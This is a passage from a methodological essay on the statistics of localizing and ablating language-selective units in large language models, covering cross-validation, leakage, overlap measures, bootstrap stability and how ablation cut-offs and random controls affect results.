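Each fold selects its own set of units, so with K = 5, LLaMA-3-8B yields five sets of 1,310 units, which may differ. How much they overlap indicates how repeatable the selection is. The procedure averages the responses across folds, so the result describes the selection method rather than any one set of units. Merging the sets can make the test circular again. If a researcher kept only the units that appeared in all five sets and reported their responses to the 480 strings, every string would have helped select the units being tested.

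An ablation needs a single set of units, so the researcher can select units once more using all the stimuli. The cross-validated result then estimates how that final set would respond to new stimuli. The estimate is slightly too low on average because each fold selected its units from fewer stimuli.

### Few folds or many

Using more folds leaves more stimuli for selection but makes the fold results harder to test. The table shows both effects for 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings. The third column uses the invented network from earlier sections, whose true d values have a standard deviation of 0.2.

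| Folds | Strings per condition used for selection | Mean true d of selected units | Stimuli shared by any two training sets | Inflation of a plain t-test over folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 0.45 | none | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 192 | 0.47 | 75% | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 216 | 0.48 | 89% | 2.0 times |
| 240 | 239 | 0.48 | 99.6% | 3.6 times |

With this many strings, using more than five folds hardly improves the selection. The number of folds matters more with ten stories per condition. In the same invented network, the selected units would have a mean true d of 0.14 with two folds and 0.19 with leave-one-item-out selection, compared with 0.20 when all ten stories are used.

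Computation is rarely a reason to prefer few folds. The network processes the 480 strings only once, and the researcher recalculates the scores for each fold from stored activations. For leave-one-item-out selection, the researcher can store totals for each unit and subtract the values for the item left out. Computation time becomes a serious concern only if every fold includes an ablation, since ten folds would then require ten runs of the language benchmarks.

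The last column shows why a t-test that treats the K fold results as independent observations understates the uncertainty. Suppose no unit has a real preference, but the noise in folds 1 and 2 happens to favour the same units. Fold 1 then helps to select units that do well on fold 2, and vice versa, so both results rise together. Any other folds are in both training sets, which also makes the selected units more alike.

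If the fold results have variance σ² and a correlation of c with one another, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (K − 1)c)/K. The t-test assumes σ²/K. It also underestimates σ², because results that move together differ less from one another. The t-value is therefore too large by a factor of

√((1 + (K − 1)c) / (1 − c)).

The factors in the table are for a network whose units are independent and have no real preference. In that case c is about 0.22 with ten folds, which doubles t, and a test at p = 0.05 would give a false positive more than a quarter of the time. If all units share a large part of the variation, c is smaller and the factor is closer to 1, so the table can't be used to correct t for a real network.

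Brain imaging studies usually avoid the problem because they have many participants. Kunert and colleagues averaged the two splits within each person, then tested the effect across 19 people. They calculated p-values by shuffling the condition labels within each person 50,000 times. A study of several independently trained models can similarly average over folds within each model and test across models.

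With only one model, the researcher can shuffle the stimulus labels many times, repeat the entire K-fold procedure after each shuffle, and compare the real result with the shuffled results. The shuffled runs have the same dependence between folds, so the researcher doesn't need a formula for c. The shuffling must preserve the structure of the stimuli, for example by swapping labels only within matched pairs.

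### Leakage between folds

If a near-copy of a held-out string remains in the training stimuli, information about the held-out stimuli still reaches the selection of units, a problem known as leakage.

Shared templates can make the held-out stimuli resemble the training stimuli. In the earlier example, 240 sentences came from 24 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each template. Suppose the controls come from 24 other templates with the same correlation. A random division into five folds puts about eight strings from each template in the training stimuli and two in the held-out fold. In a network without selective units, the top 1% of units would have an apparent d of about 0.57 if the researcher selected and tested them on the same strings, and still about 0.51 with randomly divided folds. The held-out test would remove only a tenth of the error, because the selected units respond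 to chance features of the templates, and the same templates appear in every fold.

The remedy is to assign whole groups of related stimuli to folds. If all ten strings from a template stay together, the expected d in this example falls to zero. This grouping allows at most 24 folds, and the test then has 24 independent groups per condition rather than 240 independent strings. If all the sentences come from one template, no split can show whether the units would respond the same way to sentences of another form.

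In another part of their study, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a grouped split when training a regression to predict human brain activity from the model's activations. In one of their datasets, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The researchers kept all the sentences from each passage together, in either the training set or the test set. A random split would have let the regression learn about a passage from some of its sentences and then predict responses to the others.

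Shared vocabulary is harder to remove because it does not divide the sentences into separate groups. One sentence may share "dog" with a second, which shares "park" with a third, until nearly the whole set is connected. Researchers can plan for this when they write the stimuli by dividing the nouns, verbs and adjectives into separate lists, one for each fold. They cannot do the same for function words such as "the" and "of". If these words appear in every fold, validation can show that the units generalise to new content words, but not to sentences without those function words.

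Splitting matched pairs across folds can cause the opposite error. Suppose a unit responds strongly to sentences about sports, whether or not they are grammatical. If several grammatical sentences about sports are in the training folds and their ungrammatical partners are in the held-out fold, the unit may get a high training score by accident. Its strong responses to the ungrammatical partners then lower the held-out difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

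If five random folds ignore the pairing, units without a preference would have an average held-out d of about −0.14 when the two members of each pair correlate at 0.5, and −0.37 when they correlate at 0.9. This bias could hide a real preference or make the selected units appear to prefer the controls. Keeping each pair in one fold removes the bias, and pairs built from the same template should also stay together.

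Kunert and colleagues' design could in principle have had this problem. Each participant heard both the easier and the harder version of every sentence, at least ten trials apart, and the stated constraints on trial order did not require both versions to be in the same run. Any bias would have made the language effect look smaller, but it was probably slight because responses to individual sentences account for little of the variation in a noisy scan.

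With graded controls, a group can span all four conditions. A word list made by scrambling a sentence belongs in the same fold as that sentence, and a non-word list belongs with the jabberwocky sentence it was made from.

### Nested validation

Ordinary cross-validation requires the researcher to fix the score, the range of layers and the cut-off in advance. Trying several versions and reporting the best held-out result adds another form of selection. For example, three scores, five layer ranges and four cut-offs give 60 combinations. If none of them selected truly responsive units and their results were independent, the best result would still average about 2.3 standard errors above zero. Results from similar settings usually correlate, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

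Nested validation puts one cross-validation inside another:

```
NESTED VALIDATION
for each outer fold k:
    outer training stimuli = all stimuli outside fold k
    for each combination of score, layer range and cut-off:
        run K-fold selection within the outer training stimuli
    best = the combination with the best inner result
    S[k] = the units that "best" selects from all the outer training stimuli
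    difference[k] = response of S[k] to targets - response to controls, in fold k
result = average of difference[k] over all outer folds
```

The outer fold is not used to choose the settings or the units. The chosen settings may differ between outer folds, in which case the result describes the whole procedure, including the search. With five outer and five inner folds, 60 combinations require 1,500 rankings of the network's units in the inner loops. Each inner ranking uses about 154 of the 240 strings per condition, so nesting suits large stimulus sets better than a localizer with ten stories. Groups of related stimuli must stay together in the inner folds too.

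Nesting does not help if the criterion for the best setting is poor. The average d of the selected units is almost always highest at the strictest cut-off, because a smaller set leaves out the weaker units. In the invented network, the top 0.125% of units have a mean true d of 0.60, and the top 1% have a mean of 0.48. Selecting by average d in the inner loop would give the smaller set even if the function of interest depended on many more units. A researcher needs another reason for choosing a set size, such as the number of units that can be compared across models.

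It is often simpler to fix the settings before looking at the data or to take them from other models. Reporting results for every setting also avoids having to choose the best one. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this for their ablations, using four cut-offs from 0.125% to 1%.

### A separate test set

Cross-validation was designed for scarce data, as in brain scanning. New sentences are easy to produce, so a network researcher can often select units on one set of stimuli and test them on another. This yields one set of units, which the researcher can also ablate. The test stimuli do not influence the selection, so a t-test over them avoids the problem of dependent folds. The researcher averages the selected units' responses into one value per stimulus and compares the conditions, treating stimuli from the same template or passage as a group.

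AlKhamissi and colleagues took this approach when they measured responses to the four graded conditions, using sentences and non-words that were not in the localizer. They found a brain-like pattern in the average across ten models. Three sets of random units from each model had a different profile, so the pattern was not simply a property of all the units in these networks.

The test also included arithmetic equations, C++ code and random characters, with the same number of samples and tokens as the other conditions. The new sentences and non-words test whether the units' original preference generalises to new items from the localizer's own conditions, while the equations and code test whether the units also respond to structured material that is not ordinary language. The units responded more weakly to all three added conditions, but these results are again averages over ten models and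 do not establish that each model has this profile, so the individual results would be worth plotting too.

Test items can differ from the localizer items and still reuse their material, as in the earlier example of word lists scrambled from localizer sentences. An experiment with its own materials is a good source of test items. Fedorenko and colleagues, for instance, used completely different stimuli in their first two experiments and found similar activations in both.

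A test set also loses its independence if the researcher uses it to improve the localizer. A researcher who sees a weak response to the test sentences, changes the cut-off and tests again on the same sentences has begun to select on the test set. Writing new sentences for the final measurement would solve this. The theory-of-mind localizer has ten stories of each kind, so holding out half would leave only five of each for selection. Leave-one-item-out selection makes better use of the existing stories, although writing more would improve both the selection and the test.

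## Whether the same units are selected again with new stimuli

Testing on held-out stimuli shows whether selected units keep their preference, but not whether a second run of the localizer with new sentences would find the same units. The table below compares these two outcomes in the invented network from earlier sections, where true d-values have a standard deviation of 0.2. In this example, the researcher runs the localizer twice, on separate stimulus sets of equal size, and selects the top 1% of units each time.

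| Stimuli per condition | Mean true d of selected units | Share of units found again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 23% |
| 240 | 0.48 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 68% |

Increasing the number of stimuli from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes the selected units' preference, but it triples the share of units that are selected again with new stimuli. The scores have no gap at the cut-off, so many units just below it are nearly as selective as those just above, and small sampling errors determine which ones are selected. With ten stimuli, the selected units still have a real average preference, although a second run would replace almost all of them.

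The distinction matters when researchers have several localizers for one ability. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) built four localizers for theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. The localizers cover false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral responsibility, with 100 generated stimuli per condition. In people, tasks as different as these activate the same brain region. To find out whether the four localizers also select the same units in a model, researchers have to count the units they have in common, because testing each localizer's units on held-out items of the same kind cannot show this.

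### Measuring overlap

For two sets A and B of k units each, the simplest measure is the share of one set that also belongs to the other:

o = |A ∩ B| / k.

Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of common units by the number in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Since the union contains 2k − |A ∩ B| units, each measure can be converted into the other:

J = o / (2 − o) and o = 2J / (1 + J).

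A share of 80% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.67. "50% overlap" can therefore mean either a share of 50% or a Jaccard index of 0.5, which corresponds to a share of 67%.

If two sets each contain a random 1% of a network's units, they share 1% of their units on average, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.005. In LLaMA-3-8B, that is about 13 of 1,310 units, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The overlap between real selections can vary more by chance, because a coordinate often has similar scores in neighbouring blocks, so its units in those blocks tend to enter or leave the set together. The average chance overlap always equals the cut-off, so a 5% overlap between two sets that each contain the top 5% of units is no more than chance would produce.

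Results can vary with how the stimuli are split, so *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) repeats the split ten times and reports the mean and standard deviation alongside a chance level. The paper studies circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. It warns against taking high split-half overlap as a sign of a good circuit, since some circuits in one model were stable but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

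### Two halves of a grammar benchmark

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether a localizer selects the same units with new sentences in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They mainly used the BLiMP benchmark, which has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 points of grammar. For each point, they split the pairs into two halves of 500, ran the localizer on each half, and compared the top 1% of units. Averaged over the models, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95% across the points of grammar, with a median of 82%. The range was similar for the top 0.5% of units (61% to 95%) and the top 5% (67% to 95%). For Gemma, the only model they also tested on Russian and Chinese benchmarks, mean overlap was 83% in English, 82% in Chinese and 66% in Russian.

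These figures are far above chance, but weak preferences could produce them. If the two members of a pair produce similar activations, the difference between the condition means varies little between sets of pairs, so even a small preference recurs. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the table above, if each condition had 500 unrelated stimuli, an 82% overlap would require true d-values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the stimuli were paired and the activations to the two members of each pair correlated at 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.16 would be enough.

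The researchers also divided each set into five folds of 200 pairs. The share of selected units that appeared in all five selections ranged from 21% to 84%, with a median of 51%. The smaller folds explain part of the drop from the overlap between halves, and the rest comes from excluding any unit that misses even one fold. On the same assumptions, an overlap of 82% between halves of 500 implies a little over 70% between any two folds of 200, and about 50% across all five. The lower figure therefore does not indicate extra instability.

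In a vision transformer too, circuits resembled each other more when they were extracted from more images. For each image class, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted 20 circuits at each of five sample sizes, from 8 to 128 images.

### What the shuffled labels rule out

Kryvosheieva and colleagues considered whether their localizer might return the same units for trivial reasons, such as outlier activations that rank high whatever the stimuli. The relabelling control described earlier tests this. They divided the relabelled sentences for each point of grammar into two folds of 250 pairs, and the two selections shared 1.03% of their units on average, almost exactly the chance level. With cut-offs of 0.5% and 5%, the control gave 0.54% and 4.99%. (The charts for those cut-offs print the random level as 0.00%, but it should be 0.5% and 5%.)

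The control shows that the procedure does not keep selecting the same units when the labels are meaningless. It cannot rule out that the units were selected for some other property that accompanies the real labels in both halves, because shuffling spreads that property evenly over the two conditions.

In the earlier example of 240 sentences from 24 templates, two random halves of the stimuli would share about 42% of their selected units even if no unit had a real preference, because both halves contain the same templates. Shuffling the sentence labels would still reduce the overlap to 1%, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the templates had not contributed to the 42%.

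BLiMP is less exposed to this problem because the two members of a pair come from the same template, so most of the template's effect cancels, but any regular by-product of making a sentence ungrammatical remains. For example, if the ungrammatical version of some construction usually ended in a particular kind of word, a localizer using last-token pooling would select units that respond to that kind of word, and would do so in both halves. Kryvosheieva and colleagues cite the control as evidence against template effects in general, but it excludes only effects that are unrelated to the labels.

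Research on circuits suggests that changing the form of a task can greatly change which connections are selected. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits from different variants of the same task, keeping the top 5% of connections. The average Jaccard index was between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. Two circuits of equal size with these indices would have 46% to 80% of their connections in common.

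### Other benchmarks and substituted words

A stronger test is to select units again with sentences that someone else wrote for the same kind of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys are", and for filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" belongs to a position later in the sentence. They used three additional benchmarks, SyntaxGym and two collections by research groups led by Gulordava and Linzen.

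| Sets compared | Subject-verb agreement | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP and SyntaxGym | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| BLiMP and Gulordava | 9.8% | – |
| BLiMP and Linzen | 6.1% | – |
| Within BLiMP | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Within SyntaxGym | 54.3% | 20.3% |
| Within Gulordava (two halves) | 2.4% | – |
| Within Linzen (two halves) | 58.5% | – |
| Chance | 1.0% | 1.0% |

All four cross-benchmark figures exceed chance. The paper reports a significant difference (t = 2.92, p = 0.0307), which matches a one-sided test on those four averages. A two-sided test would give a p of about 0.06. But each average covers seven models and often several pairs of phenomena, and even the lowest figure corresponds to 50 shared units in a set of 1,000, where chance predicts ten. It seems safe to conclude that some units generalise beyond BLiMP.

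It is less clear how many units are selected again. The Gulordava collection has only 40 usable pairs, so each half has 20, and the two halves overlap on 2.4% of units. The collection's overlap with BLiMP is four times as high. This can happen because BLiMP's ranking is much more precise, and a noisy ranking agrees better with a precise one than with another noisy one. The low overlap with BLiMP may therefore reflect the collection's small size more than a difference in the units involved.

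The units selected with the two halves of the Linzen benchmark overlap by 58.5%, and those selected with BLiMP's halves overlap by more than 60% for every grammatical phenomenon. The overlap between the two benchmarks is only 6.1%. Both localizers are therefore fairly repeatable, but they mostly select different units. Some of the difference may come from comparing different kinds of agreement, since BLiMP divides subject-verb agreement into several phenomena.

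The overlap figures within BLiMP would help to settle this, but the paper gives two values for what appears to be the same comparison. The average overlap between different subject-verb phenomena is 8.5% in the table and 40.29% in the main analysis. If 8.5% is correct, changing the benchmark lowers overlap little more than changing the phenomenon does, but if 40.29% is correct, it lowers overlap much more.

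The researchers used a different control to test whether the agreement units respond to any odd word. They replaced the first noun or a verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the altered sentences were still grammatical. They ran the localizer on about 1,000 original and altered sentences for nouns, and about as many for verbs. The units it selected overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33% on average.

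Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because different categories of agreement share somewhat more units with each other (15% to 23%) than with the lexical control, in which a noun or verb is swapped. But the agreement categories share only 6% to 8% of their units with other kinds of grammar, so they overlap more with the lexical control than with most other grammatical errors. This may be because agreement errors and unexpected nouns both make a sentence less predictable, and some units track predictability. The lexical control limits how much of the agreement result this could explain, but doesn't rule it out.

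A comparison within BLiMP gives better evidence that the units respond to agreement itself. Two of its phenomena test whether a determiner such as "this" or "these" matches its noun. The ungrammatical sentences have the wrong form of the noun in one phenomenon and the wrong form of the determiner in the other. The two localizers shared 86% of their units, the most of any of the 2,211 pairs of phenomena. This much overlap would be unlikely if the units merely responded to the altered word, though the same generator produced both sets of sentences.

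### Overlap at different cut-offs

Researchers also compare sets of units to test whether two abilities use the same part of a network, and the answer depends on the cut-off. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks fell into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

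They chose neurons with attribution patching instead of a localizer contrast. This method starts with two versions of a problem that have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the versions by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's answer is to that neuron. A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the change and affects the answer. These neurons are inside the feed-forward modules, whereas the units discussed so far are at the output of each block.

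Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of tasks. They then repeated the analysis at other cut-offs. The last column below gives the index for random sets.

| Neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
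| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap is significant in every row of the table, but it looks sharp in the top rows and mild in the bottom ones. Han and colleagues suggest that the most specialised neurons rank highest, and that a wider cut-off adds weaker neurons that many tasks share. They also note that some of the decline in the difference is mathematical, since large sets drawn from a limited pool must overlap.

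The chance column shows how large the mathematical part is. Subtracting the chance value from both averages in the last row changes the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5, so random overlap accounts for little of the decline. Most of it must come from neurons that really rank fairly high in several domains.

Units selected by a contrast follow the same pattern. In the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, pairs of determiner-noun phenomena shared 7.7 times as many units with each other as with other categories at a cut-off of 0.5%, 6.8 times as many at 1%, and 4.3 times as many at 5%. Overlap between two halves of the same phenomenon hardly changed over this range. A localizer can therefore be about equally repeatable at several cut-offs, even if two functions look much more separate at some of them than at others.

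Han and colleagues' figures compare different tasks, so they do not measure how repeatable each selection is. A same-domain index of 12.9% means that two tasks share 23% of their selected neurons. This could be because related tasks use mostly different neurons or because the rankings are noisy. Comparing the neurons selected from two halves of each task would distinguish these explanations. If the halves also shared only 23%, the overlap between related tasks would be as high as this measurement could show.

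### Bootstrap stability and correlated units

When there are too few stimuli to divide in half, a researcher can use a bootstrap, which draws stimuli at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, to make many new sets of the same size. The researcher selects units with each set and averages the Jaccard index over all pairs of selections.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested circuits in three small language models with 100 resampled datasets. They found that small changes in the data could produce very different circuits, and argue that the final selection step can amplify small fluctuations in the scores. A hard cut-off does this because a slightly lower score can remove a unit from the set. Even so, the circuits found can be more stable than random ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied the analysis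 choices for one task in GPT-2 small, reports an instability score of 0.27 for the circuits it found and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes that a mean Jaccard index below 0.7 should raise concern about whether a method has located particular neurons. The paper describes this threshold as an empirical guideline without a principled basis. In its own tests on Gemma 3 4B, with five resamples each, the index fell below 0.7 for trivia questions (0.47), biomedical questions (0.69) and questions from web searches (0.45).

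A fixed threshold is hard to apply here because the method selected only four to ten neurons per dataset. Two sets of four that differ by one neuron share three of the five neurons in their union, which gives an index of 0.6. Two larger sets of equal size with an index of 0.7 share 82% of their units, close to the median that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between halves. About 38 of their 67 points of grammar would fall below 0.7, even though the overlaps were at least 60 times the chance level.

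Bootstrap results also need a different chance level, because every resample comes from the same original stimuli and repeats their chance differences between conditions. In a network without selective units, two bootstrap runs of a localizer that selects the top 1% of units would share about 13% of their selected units, compared with 1% for two runs on separate stimuli.

The hallucination study illustrates why a selection can be unstable even when it predicts well. It used a regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether a model's answer was false from the activity of 348,160 neurons. The penalty grows in proportion to the total size of the weights and leaves most of them at zero. Suppose that neurons P and Q correlate at 0.95 and predict false answers equally well. Using both is barely more accurate than using one, so the regression tends to keep whichever fits the sample slightly better.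 A new sample may reverse the choice, but the predictions barely change because P and Q rise and fall together.

Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression left out. Predictions still carried over between datasets. The regression trained on web-search questions scored false biomedical answers higher than true ones 81% of the time, although the two datasets shared no selected neurons.

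A localizer based on t-values is less vulnerable to this problem. It scores each unit separately, so P and Q both rank high and can both enter the set. Correlation between units then has little effect on the average overlap between runs, but it makes the overlap vary more from one pair of runs to another, because similar units cross the cut-off together. Near the cut-off, small differences can still decide which of these similar units enter the set. Two runs may then share few units even though their sets carry much the same signal. To check for this, a researcher can average the responses across the units in each set for each stimulus in a third group, then correlate the two sets' averages across stimuli.

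## How the cut-off changes the result of ablation

With a wider cut-off, the researcher ablates more units, and the added units are less selective than those already in the set. The table shows both changes in the invented network from earlier sections, which has as many units as LLaMA-3-8B and is tested with 240 stimuli per condition.

| Cut-off | Units ablated | Mean true d of the whole set | Mean true d of the units just added |
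|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 163 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 6,553 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of units grows fortyfold while their average selectivity falls by a little over a third. If performance drops further at 5% than at 1%, the added units may matter for language, or removing any 6,553 units may damage the network. To tell which, the researcher has to ablate an equal number of random units at every cut-off and compare the two drops.

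The difference between the effects of ablating selected units and ablating random units is zero when no units are ablated and when all of them are, because the two sets are then the same. If the selected units matter more than average, the difference has to rise and then fall in between. Percentile cut-offs come from brain imaging, so there is no particular reason to expect the peak at 1%.

### Grammar units at three cut-offs

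Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured both drops at three cut-offs. For each of the 67 points of grammar, they selected units with 500 sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They also ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen units, using four separate draws. The table gives the average drop in percentage points over all seven models and all points of grammar.

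| Units ablated | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

The drop for selected units grows with the cut-off and is largest at 5%. The difference, which is the part of the drop specific to the selection, is largest at 1% and less than half as large at 5%. With only three cut-offs, its true peak could lie anywhere between 0.5% and 5%.

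The difference shrinks because random ablation becomes much more harmful. Ablating 5% of units at random instead of 1% removes five times as many units but has 7.6 times the effect, so these models seem to tolerate small disruptions much better than large ones. A study without a random control would have reported its largest drop, 15 points, at the 5% cut-off, even though ablating almost any 5% of units would have caused about 13 points of that drop.

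Widening the cut-off from 1% to 5% added 7.6 points to the drop in accuracy for selected units and 11.0 points to the drop for random ones. Drops do not simply add up, so this doesn't show that the units ranked between 1% and 5% matter less than random units. Once the top 1% have been ablated, accuracy has less room to fall because it is already closer to the level of guessing, which gets half the pairs right.

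A cleaner test would be to ablate equal-sized bands of units separately, such as the top 1%, the units ranked between 1% and 2%, and those ranked between 2% and 3%. Each ablation would remove the same number of units from an otherwise intact model, so only the selectivity of those units would change. If the damage fell steadily until it matched the damage from ablating random units, that point would be a better-justified cut-off than a round percentage.

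The models also varied widely around these averages. At the 1% cut-off, the drop was 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral and 0.76 in DeepSeek. Gemma and Mistral account for 63% of the total drop across the seven models, and the other five average 3.9 points. A peak in the average curve may therefore mostly reflect two models, and the best cut-off may differ between models.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues list their reliance on a top percentage of units as a limitation, because it may miss representations spread over many units. The figures at 5% don't show whether that happened. Removing selected units would do about as much damage as removing random ones if a grammatical ability depended slightly on a large share of the network, but also if removing any 5% of the network disrupted everything it does.

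### Language units from 0.125% to 1%

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested a narrower range of cut-offs. In ten models, they ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of language units and, for comparison, equal numbers of random units. They tested the models on the grammar benchmarks SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a collection of broader language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The next table shows the drop in their published scores after ablation, averaged over the ten models. The intact models average 80.8% on SyntaxGym, 82.7% on BLiMP and 56.5% on GLUE.

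| Units ablated | SyntaxGym: selected / random | BLiMP: selected / random | GLUE: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 18.0 / 0.4 | 11.0 / 0.2 | 7.9 / 0.2 |
| 0.25% | 26.9 / 0.4 | 15.0 / 0.1 | 10.5 / 0.7 |
| 0.5% | 40.3 / 1.0 | 19.8 / 0.6 | 16.4 / 0.8 |
| 1% | 46.4 / 2.8 | 23.9 / 1.9 | 15.2 / 2.5 |

On both grammar benchmarks, the difference between selected and random units was still growing at 1%, where it reached 43.6 points on SyntaxGym and 22.1 on BLiMP. On GLUE, it peaked at 0.5% (15.7 points) and fell to 12.7 at 1%. The best cut-off can therefore differ between benchmarks, even for the same units in the same models.

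The fall on GLUE has two causes. Random ablation did more damage at 1%, and the models that had lost their language units scored slightly better at 1% than at 0.5%. Phi-3.5-Mini accounts for that whole improvement. Its GLUE score fell from 70.7% to 33.4% when it lost the top 0.5% of units, but only to 46.3% when it lost the top 1%. Losing more language units seems unlikely to have restored an ability. A badly damaged model may give the same answer to nearly every question, and its score then depends on how often that answer is correct.

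BLiMP has a floor at 50%, and several models were close to it at the 1% cut-off. Gemma-2B scored 51.6%, LLaMA-2-13B 51.4% and Gemma-7B 49.0%. Ablating more selected units can do no further damage in these models, but ablating more random units can, so the difference between the two would shrink at wider cut-offs even if the added units were important. The difference between two sets of units also looks smaller than it is when scores are near the floor.

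At the narrowest cut-off, AlKhamissi and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.8 for the drop from ablating language units, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, and a d of 0.1 for random units. A test on ten models could not give a p-value that small, since a d of 0.8 with ten observations gives a t of at most 2.5. The test presumably counted the benchmarks' many subtasks as separate observations, although scores on different subtasks tend to fall together when a model is damaged. Still, all ten models had a lower average score over the three benchmarks after losing their top 0.125% of language units.

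That drop varied greatly between models. With 0.125% of units ablated, Gemma-2B lost an average of 24.3 points across the benchmarks, while LLaMA-3.1-8B lost only 1.6. With 1% ablated, eight times as many units, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 21.2 points, about thirteen times as much. A study of this model alone might have found almost no effect at 0.125% and a severe language deficit at 1%.

The two studies can also be compared on BLiMP at the 1% cut-off. Removing random units lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both (1.9 and 1.7 points), but removing language units lowered it by 23.9 points and removing grammar units by 7.6. The models differ, but both studies include Mistral-7B, which lost 21.6 points without its language units and 12.7 without its grammar units. The contrast between sentences and non-words apparently finds units that much more of the model's processing depends on. A cut-off that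 works for one contrast may therefore be too wide or too narrow for another.

### The value that replaces the activation

The difference between ablating selected and random units also depends on the value that replaces their activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their 1% ablation with a mean value instead of zero.

| Replacement at 1% | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Difference |
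|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

When units' activations were replaced with their means instead of set to zero, the drop for selected units barely changed, but the drop for random units more than tripled, and the difference between them shrank by almost two thirds. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 5% has about as large an effect. This result is surprising because replacing activations with their means should disrupt the network less than setting them to zero.

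The way the researchers computed the mean probably explains this. For each model and point of grammar, they averaged the activations of all units in all layers at the last token of the grammatical sentences, then set every ablated unit to that single number. Mean ablation usually sets each unit to its own average.

Suppose a unit has a mean activation of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the researcher replaces its activation with a constant c. The average squared change is

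σ² + (μ − c)².

Setting c to the unit's own mean gives a mean squared change of σ², the smallest any constant can produce. Setting c to zero gives σ² + μ². For a unit with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1, the two values are 1 and 401. If the average over the whole network is close to zero, setting c to that average affects this unit nearly as much as setting it to zero.

In five of the seven models, the overall mean was close to zero, with a magnitude of about 0.00001 to 0.0001. Zero and mean ablation produced almost identical results across the points of grammar in these models, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, whose overall mean was often clearly different from zero.

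Random ablation should also have had nearly the same effect under both methods in the five models with a mean near zero. If so, almost all the extra damage came from Gemma and GPT2-XL. For the average loss across the seven models to increase by 4.14 points, those two would have to lose about 29 more points combined. Giving hundreds of unrelated units the same non-zero value could well cause a loss that large, since it adds a constant signal that the later layers did not receive in training.

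Kryvosheieva and colleagues present mean ablation as a check that their result does not depend on the type of ablation. Removing the selected units still did more harm than removing random ones. But the check does not address Hanna and colleagues' objection that zero can be an abnormal value for a unit, because in five models the replacement value was also practically zero. Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would address the objection, and the researcher could compute that average from the selection sentences. The comparison would be most informative at several cut-offs, because the harm from abnormal values probably accumulates as more units receive them.

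### Designing the random control

A random control has to match the selected set in everything that affects damage except selectivity. Matching only the number of units leaves several differences.

The first decision is how many random sets to draw. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three per model, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues used four. If the drops from different draws have a standard deviation of s, the 95% confidence interval for their mean extends 2.5s on either side with three draws, 1.6s with four and 0.5s with twenty. With three draws in a single model, a selected set that is no better than random has a one-in-four chance of doing more damage than all three random sets. Lowering that chance to one in twenty takes 19 draws. Averaging over models helps with claims about models in general, but not about any one of them.

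A small number of random draws can hide how much the effect of ablation varies, as the Gemma-2B results show. Randomly ablating 0.5% of the model's units lowered its SyntaxGym score by less than a point, but randomly ablating 1% lowered it from 80.2% to 65.9%, averaged over three draws. Gemma-2B was the only one of five models whose continuation of "The quick brown fox" changed after random ablation, to "jumped over the lazy lamb". Without Gemma-2B, the average drop on SyntaxGym from random ablation at 1% would be 1.5 points instead of 2.8.

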